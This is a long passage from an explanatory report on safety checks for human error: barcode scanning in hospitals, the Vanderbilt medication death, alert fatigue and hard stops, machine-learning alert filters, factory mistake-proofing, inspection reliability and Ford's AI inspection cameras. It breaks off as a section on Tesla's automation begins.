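Giving staff feedback on their scanning costs almost nothing and seems to help. Grailey, Brazier and Franklin (2024), in *Raising the barcode*, tested weekly feedback to nurses and compared the change in scanning with the change elsewhere. According to Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*, senior staff delivered the results at shift handovers, encouraged friendly competition and emphasised successes. Scanning of medicines rose from 15% to 38%, so nurses were still giving most doses without a scan.

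Local leadership produced a similar result in the London trust. A senior nurse on one neurology ward ran a campaign with the slogan "we scan because we can" and praised the colleagues who scanned most. She and other senior nurses also asked staff what was going wrong and tried to fix it. Scanning rose from under 20% of medicines to over 55%, while on a similar neurology ward without a campaign it fell to about 10%. This comparison covers only two wards and was not a trial. The campaign was also still running when the data ended, so scanning might fall once it stops.

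Better equipment may also help. Epic Research's *Improved barcode scanning for medication administration with mobile devices* reports that emergency department staff scanned as required for 96.8% of doses with a mobile device and 85.1% with a computer. The gap was smaller in other departments. These figures come from the company that makes the records software, and staff may have chosen the computer for doses that were harder to scan. But the result fits the complaints about carts and cables.

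Many hospitals combine several measures to raise scanning rates. Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025), in *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, describe a project that used team briefings, smartphones that could scan, and a public list of each nurse's scanning rate. In the three months before the project began, between 33% and 58% of nurses met the target of scanning 95% of the time. Six months into the project, 83% did. The project had no comparison group, and the results don't show which of the three measures worked.

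All of these projects measured scanning, and none of the results shows whether patients suffered fewer errors. Scanning a copied wristband raises the scanning rate as much as scanning a real one. A nurse whose name is on a public list has a reason to scan more, but also to carry a spare barcode. A hospital that publishes individual rates should therefore also send someone to watch a few medicine rounds.

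The Dutch findings suggest that giving each nurse fewer patients or less to do could also help. Van der Veen and colleagues propose letting pharmacy technicians give out medicines, though they acknowledge that this could be expensive and that technicians would know less about the patients. The proposal also needs a proper trial. People need enough time to use a machine check, so an employer who installs one and then cuts staff may lose much of the benefit.

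### The death at Vanderbilt

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows how several of these weaknesses can combine. In December 2017, a 75-year-old woman recovering from a brain bleed needed a scan, and a physician ordered a sedative, midazolam. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, knew the drug by its brand name, Versed. She typed "VE" into an electronic dispensing cabinet, which listed medicines by their generic names, and didn't find it. She then switched the cabinet to its override setting, which opened a longer list, typed the same letters and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

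Vaught had several chances to notice that she had the wrong drug. The vial's cap had a warning that the drug causes paralysis, and vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas midazolam comes ready to inject. But the area where the patient was waiting had no barcode scanner. Vaught gave the injection and left. The patient stopped breathing, and died the next day.

Scanning should catch this kind of slip, but the hospital had the technology on its wards and not in that room. Vaught might not have heeded the alert, since she had already missed other warnings. But a message that this patient had no order for vecuronium would have been much more specific than a general caution on a cabinet that nurses often overrode.

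In court, prosecutors presented Vaught as a nurse who had recklessly ignored one warning after another. Her defence replied that overrides were a daily routine at Vanderbilt, where a new records system had caused delays at the cabinets. A hospital official testified that those problems had been solved weeks before the death. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

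Both sides had a point. Vaught failed to read a label, which no software problem can excuse, and the hospital had left a room where patients received sedatives without the check it used elsewhere. But Vaught had admitted her mistake promptly, and the American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting such errors could discourage others from reporting theirs. Losing those reports would seriously hurt any hospital that relies on machine checks, because a scanner's log doesn't show when a barcode has been taped to a cart. Managers have to see it themselves or hear about it from a nurse who isn't afraid to tell them.

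## Alert fatigue and hard stops

The prosecution and the defence in the Vanderbilt case could both have been right about the ignored warnings, because people who see many needless warnings tend to respond less to all of them. Researchers call this *alert fatigue* and have studied it mostly in software that warns physicians as they order medicines, for example about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. The software follows fixed rules, but unlike a barcode scanner, it flags problems with the order itself, as an AI check might.

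### Why most alerts are false

Suppose physicians write 1,000 orders and 10 of them contain an error. A check that flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct orders gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Its precision is 9 out of 59, or about 15%. The general formula is:

precision = (error rate × detection rate) ÷ (error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

Even if the check caught every error, precision, the share of alerts that are right, would rise only to 17%. Halving the false alarm rate, the share of correct orders that the check flags, would instead raise precision to 27%. For half of the alerts to be right, the check could flag no more than about 0.9% of correct orders.

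Precision also falls when people make fewer mistakes. If only one order in 1,000 were wrong, fewer than 2% of the same check's alerts would point to an error. Computer security is an extreme case. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, cites measurements from one large site where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

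Real checks in hospitals can have low precision for more mundane reasons. On a British ward where nurses scanned 243 doses, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* recorded 14 warnings, of which one identified a real error, a precision of 7%. In seven of the other 13 cases, the system could not identify the dose from its barcode. In three, the prescription allowed a range of doses and the nurse had to type in the amount. In two, the patient needed half a tablet and the system flagged the whole tablet as an overdose. The last warning was for a dose given early. Fourteen warnings are too few for a reliable percentage, and the ward had been scanning for only four days. But most of these false alarms came from gaps in the set-up that a hospital could fix.

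A much larger study shows why a low rate of useful alerts can be hard to interpret. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) examined 127,458 alerts at a hospital and its clinics in Chicago. An alert appeared when a physician ordered one of certain drugs and the patient's list of diagnoses contained no reason for it, such as metformin for someone with no record of diabetes. The researchers looked for cases where the physician dropped the order and chose a drug with a similar name within five minutes. Two clinicians then read the patient's chart, and the case counted as a caught mix-up only if neither found a plausible reason for the first drug. The study found 176 caught mix-ups, or 0.14% of alerts.

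The hospital had introduced the alerts to make physicians complete the list of diagnoses, so an alert that led someone to add "diabetes" worked as intended. The 0.14% figure is therefore not the alerts' precision. It also doesn't show how often physicians heeded the alerts, because nobody knows how many saw the alert and ordered the wrong drug anyway.

The rate also varied enormously between drugs. Six of the 19 alerts for nitroprusside exposed a mix-up with nitroglycerin, compared with one of the 13,625 alerts for simvastatin. Nineteen alerts is a small sample, but a hospital that wanted only to catch mix-ups could probably drop most of the alerts and miss few of them. In a later test in two hospital systems, wrong-drug orders declined from week to week after such alerts began, but wrong-patient orders did not change significantly (Lambert, 2022).

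### Right and wrong overrides

Physicians override most alerts about medicines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which physicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Pharmacists and physicians who later read the patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

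A high override rate alone doesn't show that a check has failed. Two groups of physicians could each receive the 59 alerts in the example above and override 85% of them, with very different results. The first group overrides the 50 false alerts and corrects all nine errors. The second also overrides 50 alerts, but these include all nine true ones, and it needlessly changes nine correct orders. In the second group, 41 of the 50 overrides (82%) are appropriate, even though the check prevents no errors.

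The heed rate would distinguish the two groups, but to calculate it, researchers would have to know which of the accepted alerts were correct. They rarely check this. The published figures do give an upper limit, because at best every accepted alert was correct:

highest possible heed rate = accepted alerts ÷ (accepted alerts + inappropriate overrides)

Two of the studies in the review show how much this matters. Nanji and colleagues found that physicians overrode 81.9% of allergy alerts for hospital patients and that 96.5% of those overrides were appropriate, so the heed rate could have been as high as 86%. Cho and colleagues found that physicians overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate, so the heed rate was at most 28%. A manager who compared only the override rates would think the kidney alerts were working slightly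 better.

Overriding an alert inappropriately can harm patients. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues cite, actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate if the patient was already at high risk, which may explain some of the gap.

The reasons physicians enter are a poor guide to whether an override was right. The most common are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Both are good reasons if true, but the review found no confirmation that physicians had done the monitoring. At a hospital in Alabama, physicians told researchers informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

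### Why people stop responding

Researchers have proposed several causes of alert fatigue. People may get more alerts than they have time to consider, grow used to an alert they see repeatedly, or learn from experience that the alerts are usually wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. Sending fewer alerts would help with overload, changing an alert's appearance might help if people had grown used to it, and only lowering the share of false alerts would restore trust.

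*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested some of these ideas on records from 112 physicians and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

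For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was 5 percentage points higher. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. This seems to conflict with the Dutch finding that nurses with more patients bypassed the scanner more often. However, the two studies measured different things, and a yearly total of visits doesn't show whether a clinician was in a hurry when a particular reminder appeared.

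These comparisons are observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed from the others in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also mention an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. That review is weaker evidence because hospitals differ in their software and patients, whereas the New York clinicians all used the same system.

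Evidence that people simply get used to an alert is mixed. The New York researchers followed six new reminders from their introduction and found no steady decline in acceptance. In another study they cite, the response rate for alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. People may get used to an alert faster when responding is a favour to someone else than when it helps with the patient's care, but nobody appears to have tested this.

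Learned distrust could explain some of the effect of repetition. A physician who had a good reason to reject an alert about a patient in March probably has the same reason in June, and will expect the next alert to be just as useless. Evidence from bedside monitoring also points to distrust. Of the 48 studies of alerts in the 2026 review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent false alarms to a weaker response from staff, and in some cases staff switched the alarms off.

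Staff can distrust alerts so much that they no longer complain about them. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of the hospital's poor alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A hospital that surveyed its staff about annoying alerts might mistake such answers for evidence that the alerts worked well.

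The Alabama hospital may have reached this stage. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians there overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Clinicians who weighed each alert would presumably have paid more attention to the dangerous ones, so habit is a plausible explanation. But most of the alerts may also have been useless. In 90% of cases, the drug ordered was related to the one on the patient's allergy list but not the same, and in 70% the patient had received the ordered drug before. Both explanations could be true, since useless alerts would create the habit.

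A few badly designed alerts can cause much of the alert fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for allergies and drug interactions. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent one interrupted physicians who opened a new patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff overrode it 99% of the time, or about 300,000 times in six months. Several others existed mainly to satisfy regulators.

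An alert can also get worse without anyone changing it. One of the 11 alerts was shown to staff when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. It started appearing much more often in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The technical team found no fault in the software. Similar changes in hospital practice could affect an AI check, and somebody would have to review its alerts regularly to notice.

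### Reminders, warnings and mandatory changes

If people ignore alerts, a hospital can make the alerts harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that used three strengths of alert. The hospital's rule-based software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. After a reminder, the physician could issue the prescription unchanged. After a warning, the physician had to revise it or enter a reason, which a pharmacist sometimes reviewed. A mandatory alert required a revision.

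| Strength of check | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences are large, but they don't measure how much an alert's strength changes behaviour, because the hospital did not assign strengths at random. Different kinds of problem may have received alerts of different strengths. Physicians withdrew 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug did not fit the diagnosis. If the clearest errors tended to get the strongest alerts, physicians would have corrected more of them whatever the strength of the alert.

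The result for mandatory alerts is also nearly true by definition, because the software would not issue those prescriptions without a revision. For this reason, Tang and colleagues left alert strength out of their main statistical model. A stopped prescription is not necessarily a prevented error, since "irrational" meant only that the prescription broke one of the software's rules. After pharmacists revised the rule on children's doses of one nasal spray in April 2024, the number of prescriptions flagged for that spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, presumably because of the new rule rather than worse prescribing. Physicians withdrew most of the prescriptions flagged for the spray over the year.

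The best evidence on hard stops comes from a randomised trial by Strom and colleagues (2010) at two hospitals in Philadelphia. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding when taken with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The hospitals' pharmacists already telephoned physicians who ordered both, but some physicians still prescribed them together.

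The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 physicians and nurse practitioners either to the usual telephone calls or to an alert that blocked the second drug. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of alerts, compared with 13.5% of the times an alert would have appeared in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

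The ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the alert to half of the clinicians. Six months later, it stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively when appropriate. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by these delays. But alerts in this group had involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay or omission that the board considered serious.

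Nobody counted how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it is unknown whether it did more good than harm. The case also suggests that precision does not solve every problem with alerts. The drug interaction was real each time, but some patients needed one of the drugs urgently enough to justify the risk, and the software could not identify those patients.

Prescribing alerts do not typically cause this kind of harm. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. It singles out the Philadelphia trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart operations.

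A hard stop is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delays it causes. In the example with nine true alerts and about 50 false ones, suppose a warning leads physicians to correct half of the nine errors and does no harm when it is false. A hard stop that made them correct all nine would prevent 4.5 more errors but delay about 50 correct treatments. It would be better than the warning only if an error were more than about 11 times as harmful as a delay. If there were only nine false alerts, it would be better if an error were more than twice as harmful.

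Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for drug interactions, partly because physicians often override those alerts wrongly. But in the studies they reviewed, the share of interaction overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. A hard stop might be sensible at a hospital where few overrides are appropriate, but dangerous at one where nearly all are. A hospital therefore needs to know how precise its own alerts are before it blocks orders. The same is true of an AI check, whose precision could change with every new version of the model.

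### Making everyone pause

A check can also interrupt everyone briefly without trying to detect who is making a mistake. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested this on orders that physicians enter in the wrong patient's record. Barcode scanning would later confirm these orders as correct. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports 58 of these errors per 100,000 orders.

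One trial of ways to prevent wrong-patient orders randomly divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. The third ordered as usual. Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, while typing reduced them by 40%. Typing the details requires at least some thought about who the patient is, whereas a clinician can click without reading.

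To count errors, the researchers looked for orders that a clinician withdrew within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 such cases they checked, 170 were real mistakes. This method misses wrong-patient orders that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to cause harm. It seems reasonable to expect that these unnoticed errors fell too, but the trial didn't measure them.

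*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that typing in the details added 6.6 seconds to each session in this trial and about 4 to 6 seconds in an emergency department that adopted the idea. Clinicians also didn't need anyone's permission to continue, so the requirement was a much milder obstacle than the one in Philadelphia.

Short mandatory pauses can add up to a lot of time when everyone must take them. NEJM Journal Watch describes five New York emergency departments where physicians had to wait at least 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but the checks took about 2.1 minutes per shift, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error avoided. That could be worthwhile if the error would have killed someone, but physicians would have caught many of these errors themselves.

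More restrictive software does not always help. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups* describes a later randomised trial by Adelman's group, in which clinicians who could open only one patient's record at a time made about as many wrong-patient orders as those who could open several, roughly 90 per 100,000 in both groups. A change that interrupted nobody worked well in a newborn intensive care unit. The hospital stopped giving babies temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and used the mother's first name instead, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, although this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial.

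### Filtering and ranking alerts with machine learning

Machine learning could raise precision without anyone rewriting hundreds of rules. Developers train a model on past alerts, using facts about each case and a record of whether the alert mattered. The model then estimates how likely a new alert is to matter. A *filter* hides low-scoring alerts, while a *ranking* keeps them all and puts the most important first.

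In the example of 1,000 orders, a filter that removed 80% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones would leave about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 45%, but the detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%. If people heeded the same share of correct alerts as before, the filter would save time but let more errors through. If they had heeded half of the correct alerts before, they would have to heed more than about 56% of the remaining ones for the filter to prevent more errors. That seems achievable, given how strongly acceptance fell with the number of reminders in New York, but a hospital would have to measure whether it happened.

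There is little evidence from working hospitals. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, conclude that suppressing alerts with machine learning is feasible, but the support comes from single hospitals. Their search ended in March 2024, so it missed tests of the much stronger models released since. Ndichu and colleagues found the same weakness in computer security, where researchers have studied the problem intensively. Of the 87 studies at the core of their survey, only a few tested a system in a real security centre. Most used public datasets or simulations, which may not include the changes in software and behaviour that cause a filter to make mistakes.

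Simple rules can also filter out some alerts. Masud and colleagues suggest that the Alabama hospital could safely hide between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patients had taken the drug before. The lower figure is safer because it includes only patients who received the drug after the allergy was already on record, whereas some of the others may have had the allergic reaction to that earlier dose. Even the lower figure assumes that the earlier dose was harmless, which a record that a nurse gave the drug doesn't prove. Hiding 52% of the alerts would halve the interruptions but barely improve precision, because even if the hospital kept every alert that physicians had accepted, they would still override about 98% of the remaining alerts.

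Any model that learns from people's responses to alerts has a training data problem, because hospitals have millions of records of overrides but few expert judgements of whether the alert was right. A model trained to predict overrides will learn to hide whatever physicians ignore, including the kidney alerts that they were mostly wrong to ignore. At the Alabama hospital, a model that hid every allergy alert would have matched the physicians' response 98.9% of the time. An AI that reads a patient's notes and test results might instead judge whether the alert makes sense for that patient. Trials of language models as checks on clinicians have begun to measure how people respond.

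Hiding a true alert is worse than showing it to a tired physician, who might still act on it. Hiding it also leaves no override in the log for anyone to question later. A filter can cause a common-mode failure, in which one flaw affects many patients. If it undervalues allergies recorded at another hospital, every patient with such a record loses the protection of those alerts. In computer security, attackers who discover what a filter ignores can exploit it.

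Without a filter, people still don't read every alert. Ndichu and colleagues describe overwhelmed security analysts who write blanket rules to suppress alerts or look only at those marked severe, which also creates blind spots. A good filter could easily be safer than these habits. Ranking alerts instead of hiding them also lets people check the lower ones on a quiet day, though on a busy day they may never reach them.

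A hospital can first run a filter in the background, as with any new check, and have experts review the alerts it would have hidden. In the example, only about one in 45 hidden alerts would be true, so the experts would need to read several hundred to find ten. Such a small sample may not justify hiding alerts about errors that could kill a patient, and a hospital could exempt those alerts from the filter.

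## Error-proofing, inspection and robots in factories

A physician who receives an alert has to stop and judge whether the software is right. Factories can often avoid this by arranging the work so that a mistake is obvious to the worker who just made it. They have also gone much further than hospitals in replacing workers, so manufacturing has long experience of both checking human work and replacing it, sometimes in the same factory.

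### A dish with two springs

In the 1960s, the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo studied a factory where workers assembled a small switch with two push buttons. Each button needed a spring under it, and workers sometimes left a spring out. According to Omnex (2018), a consultancy that teaches his methods, Shingo distinguished between forgetting and "forgetting that one has forgotten". Telling people to be careful does little about the second kind, because a worker who thinks the switch is finished has no reason to look again.

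*A Brief Tutorial* describes his solution. The worker first puts two springs from the bin in a small dish, then assembles the switch. If a spring is left in the dish at the end, the switch is missing one, and the worker can open the switch and add it. Shingo called such devices *poka-yoke*, usually translated as mistake-proofing.

The dish makes a hidden error visible within seconds, but the check can fail in three ways. If a worker puts both springs under the same button, the dish is empty but the switch is faulty. If the worker counts out three springs, the leftover one raises a false alarm, although opening the switch will settle it. If the worker takes springs straight from the bin, there is no check. *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection* (2014), a critique by a manufacturing consultant, objects that the dish adds a handling step. Busy people drop extra steps, as the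 nurses did with their scanners. A sturdier version might release exactly two springs at a time and hold the finished switch in place until the dish was empty. That would be a hard stop, but a mistaken one would delay the worker by only a few seconds.

The dish works by counting, while other devices use shape or sequence. qms2go's *Correcting Human Errors the Japanese Way with Poka-Yoke* describes workers who sometimes loaded left-hand car panels into the press for right-hand ones, because the two differed only in the position of a small hole. A peg that fits the hole in the correct panel and keeps the wrong one from lying flat would prevent the error without anyone having to notice it. To control sequence, an engineer can wire a tool so that it will not start until the worker has finished the previous step.

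*Poka-Yoke*, an encyclopedia entry, lists mistake-proofing, feedback and source inspection as the parts of Japanese "zero defect" quality control. Source inspection looks for the conditions that lead to a defect, whereas inspection at the end of the line can only separate good products from bad ones. Errors found early are also quicker to fix. Jason Barger, who manages inspection cameras at Ford, said at a conference covered by WardsAuto (2026) that a loose electrical connector takes a second to push into place at the workstation, but several hours to fix if the fault turns up after the car is complete.

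Accounts of Shingo's story usually omit the number of faulty switches before and after the dish, and many come from people who sell training in the method. The dish almost certainly helped, but there is no figure to compare with those for barcode scanning. The example is still useful to anyone considering an AI check, because a cheap change to the work may remove the error altogether. The newborn unit that stopped calling babies "Babygirl" made a similar change.

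### How many defects inspectors miss

Where mistake-proofing is impossible, factories have traditionally paid people to look for defects. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, has a strong interest in how well this works. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that inspectors make about one error per 1,000 items on the simplest accept-or-reject tasks, but that error rates of 20% to 30% are typical of most inspection work. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good items. Yet the engineers who write inspection procedures often assume that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

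The 20–30% range dates from 1975, but newer results are no more reassuring. See and colleagues cite detection rates of around 50% for inspections that use a penetrating liquid to mark surface cracks. In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), experienced inspectors examined 100 foil tabs from safety-critical weapon components after being trained to 90% accuracy. They took about a minute per tab, yet in preliminary results their accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect, so an average would hide the defects that almost everyone misses.

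Repeating an inspection helps less than one might expect. If three inspections each missed 25% of defects independently, fewer than 2% would remain. Torbeck (2010) describes a drug manufacturer whose inspectors checked every vial three times and still missed lint and black specks in some. The second inspection rejected more vials than the first, so unless the inspectors were rejecting good vials, the first must have found fewer than half of the defects.

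Pace and time on task both affect accuracy. Inspectors with too little time miss defects, while those with too much start to see defects that aren't there. See and colleagues give a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection, the length of the sessions in Mackworth's clock experiment. Hiring better inspectors would help, but no one knows how to identify them. Sandia's researchers tested more than 1,000 airport security officers and found large differences between individuals, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in how accurately they searched bags.

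The hardest problem for inspectors is that defects can be very rare. In a plant with one defect per million parts, an inspector who examined 5,000 parts a day would find a defect about once every 200 working days. Human detection is ineffective at such rates, according to See and colleagues. Manufacturers instead monitor the process for signs that defects are about to become more common, a method called *statistical process control*.

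Suppose a machine drills holes with an average diameter of 10.00 mm and a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, and a hole is acceptable if it is within 0.10 mm of the target. If the diameters follow a normal distribution, about 0.6 holes per million are defective. If drill wear then shifts the average to 10.04 mm, about 1,350 holes per million are too large. An inspector who measured five holes would have less than a 1% chance of finding a defective one. But the average of five holes normally varies by only about 0.009 mm, so an average near 10.04 mm is off target by more than four times that amount, and the inspector can stop the machine before finding any defects.

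This would be a good way to monitor an AI system whose serious errors are too rare for auditors to count. It requires a measurable quantity that changes before the errors appear. That quantity is obvious for a drill, but for a model that renews prescriptions, somebody would have to find one and show that it changes early enough for people to act.

### Cameras that inspect circuit boards

Electronics manufacturers have given much of this searching to machines. In automated optical inspection, a camera photographs each circuit board, and software compares the image with what a good board should look like to find parts that are missing, crooked or badly soldered. When the software flags a good part, the industry calls it a *false call*. This can happen because a shiny solder joint reflects the light differently or a new supplier's part is a slightly different colour. A person at a review station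 looks at a picture of each flagged part and decides whether the fault is real.

The person who reviews the system's alerts can undo much of its work. Suppose that a factory makes 1,000 boards with 500 parts each, and that 50 of the 500,000 parts are defective. A system that detects 96% of the defects and flags one good part in 1,000 will produce 48 true alerts and about 500 false ones. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a quarter of the true alerts, 36 defects get fixed and 14 leave the factory, two because the system missed them and 12 because the reviewer dismissed them. A system that detected every defect would get at most two more defects fixed, while a reviewer who dismissed only 10% of true alerts would get about seven more fixed.

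A quarter may be too pessimistic, because the reviewer sees one marked part at a time and doesn't have to search the board. See and colleagues identify searching as the step people are least likely to do well. But more than nine in ten of the images show nothing wrong, which can cause alert fatigue. Better lighting or reference images can reduce false calls without making the software miss more defects.

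See and colleagues say that optical inspection reduces variation without eliminating error, and they share Bainbridge's worry about turning active workers into passive monitors. In 2017, optical inspection had improved the checking of flat parts and surfaces at one American weapons plant but was not yet reliable enough for three-dimensional ones. Image recognition has improved greatly since then. The results of two older experiments are dated because they tested old machines. One, from 1983, found that neither unaided people nor full automation worked well at finding visual defects. The other, from 1993, found that people, sensors and computers usually did better together than any of them alone.

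### Ford's cameras on the assembly line

Ford uses AI to check assembly workers while they work, on a larger scale than any hospital. MVPro Media's *From recall crisis to vision driven precision* describes Ford's two systems. AiTriz analyses live video at more than 30 points on the line. The Mobile AI Vision System (MAIVS) takes still pictures with ordinary smartphones at many more points.

According to WardsAuto, a MAIVS station first identifies the vehicle and which parts that version should have. The phone photographs the area to be checked, such as a connector or a door panel, and a model trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies passes or fails it. If it fails, the system logs the problem, the worker corrects it on the spot where possible, and a supervisor called a process coach closes the case and releases the vehicle. Ford can also stop the line. Unlike most medication alerts,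 this check has a second person to confirm the repair.

Coverage should be nearly complete wherever Ford has put a camera, because the phones can photograph passing vehicles automatically and no worker has to remember to scan anything. Places without a camera have no coverage. MVPro Media counted almost 700 MAIVS inspection points in North America in 2025, and WardsAuto reports more than 1,000 workstations at 17 plants in 2026.

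Ford says that MAIVS has made 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems that a worker might have missed, or about one in every 375 inspections. Nobody outside Ford knows what share of defects the system catches, because the number it missed isn't known. The 400,000 may also include false alarms. If the system wrongly failed one good assembly in 1,000, about 150,000 of the flagged problems would not be real defects. Ford could work out the number of false alarms from its own records, since the process coach has to close each case.

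Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford rose within a year from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in the JD Power survey of initial quality. But Ford changed many things together. At its Kentucky truck plant, it increased the number of AI inspection tools sixfold for a new model and also added 203 human inspectors. Over three years, it has hired 350 veteran engineers, who run weekly design reviews to find weak points before a part reaches the factory, an approach similar to Shingo's inspection at the source. Recalls, which follow defects by years, were still expected to cost more than $1 billion in 2026.

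Reports differ on whether the AI itself worked. WhichCar, citing Bloomberg, writes that the fault-finding technology did not meet Ford's expectations, and OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) lists the case in a database of AI incidents. Ford credits the cameras with part of its recovery. The two accounts may concern different tools. Charles Poon, the executive whose admission started the story, runs hardware engineering and said the company had mistakenly expected good results from simply giving AI its design requirements. That sounds more like AI for designing cars than cameras for checking connectors. If so, Ford failed to listen to experienced people while relying on a tool that needed their knowledge, and the case provides little evidence against machine checks on the line.

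Assembly workers have objected to some kinds of monitoring. In 2019, a contract between Ford and the United Auto Workers allowed trials of video recording, motion tracking and devices that map where people walk. Labor Notes' *UAW Just Agreed to Let Ford Use Technology to Monitor Assembly Workers* quotes Scott Houldieson, an electrician at Ford's Chicago plant, who expected "a digital industrial engineer following your every move" to speed up the work. Under the agreement, the technology would not be the sole basis for discipline. Houldieson took this to mean it would be part of the basis. A union spokesman replied that no trial would go ahead without the local branch's consent.

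These tools differ from MAIVS, which photographs the car, but it is easy to move from inspecting cars to monitoring workers. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence could put jobs in jeopardy* describes cameras from the company Invisible AI that track assembly workers' movements and can store two months of data. Apart from the question of rights, disciplining workers for flagged errors could lead them to hide others, a danger nurses also saw in the Vanderbilt prosecution.

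Factory workers also bypass devices that protect their own bodies. On many machines, opening the guard trips a switch that stops the motor. In 2006, the German accident insurers' federation HVBG estimated that people bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. A guard can block the operator's view or prevent adjustments while the machine runs. These operators risked their own fingers, not patients' safety as the nurses who copied wristbands did, so personal danger is evidently not enough to keep people using a badly fitting safeguard. Designing a guard that people can work with probably does more to prevent this than adding another warning notice.

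### Tesla's retreat from automation

Carmakers have used robots for decades. Robots weld and paint well because each car body arrives in the same position and the task never changes. Final assembly is harder for them because it involves cables, soft trim and parts that arrive loose in a box.

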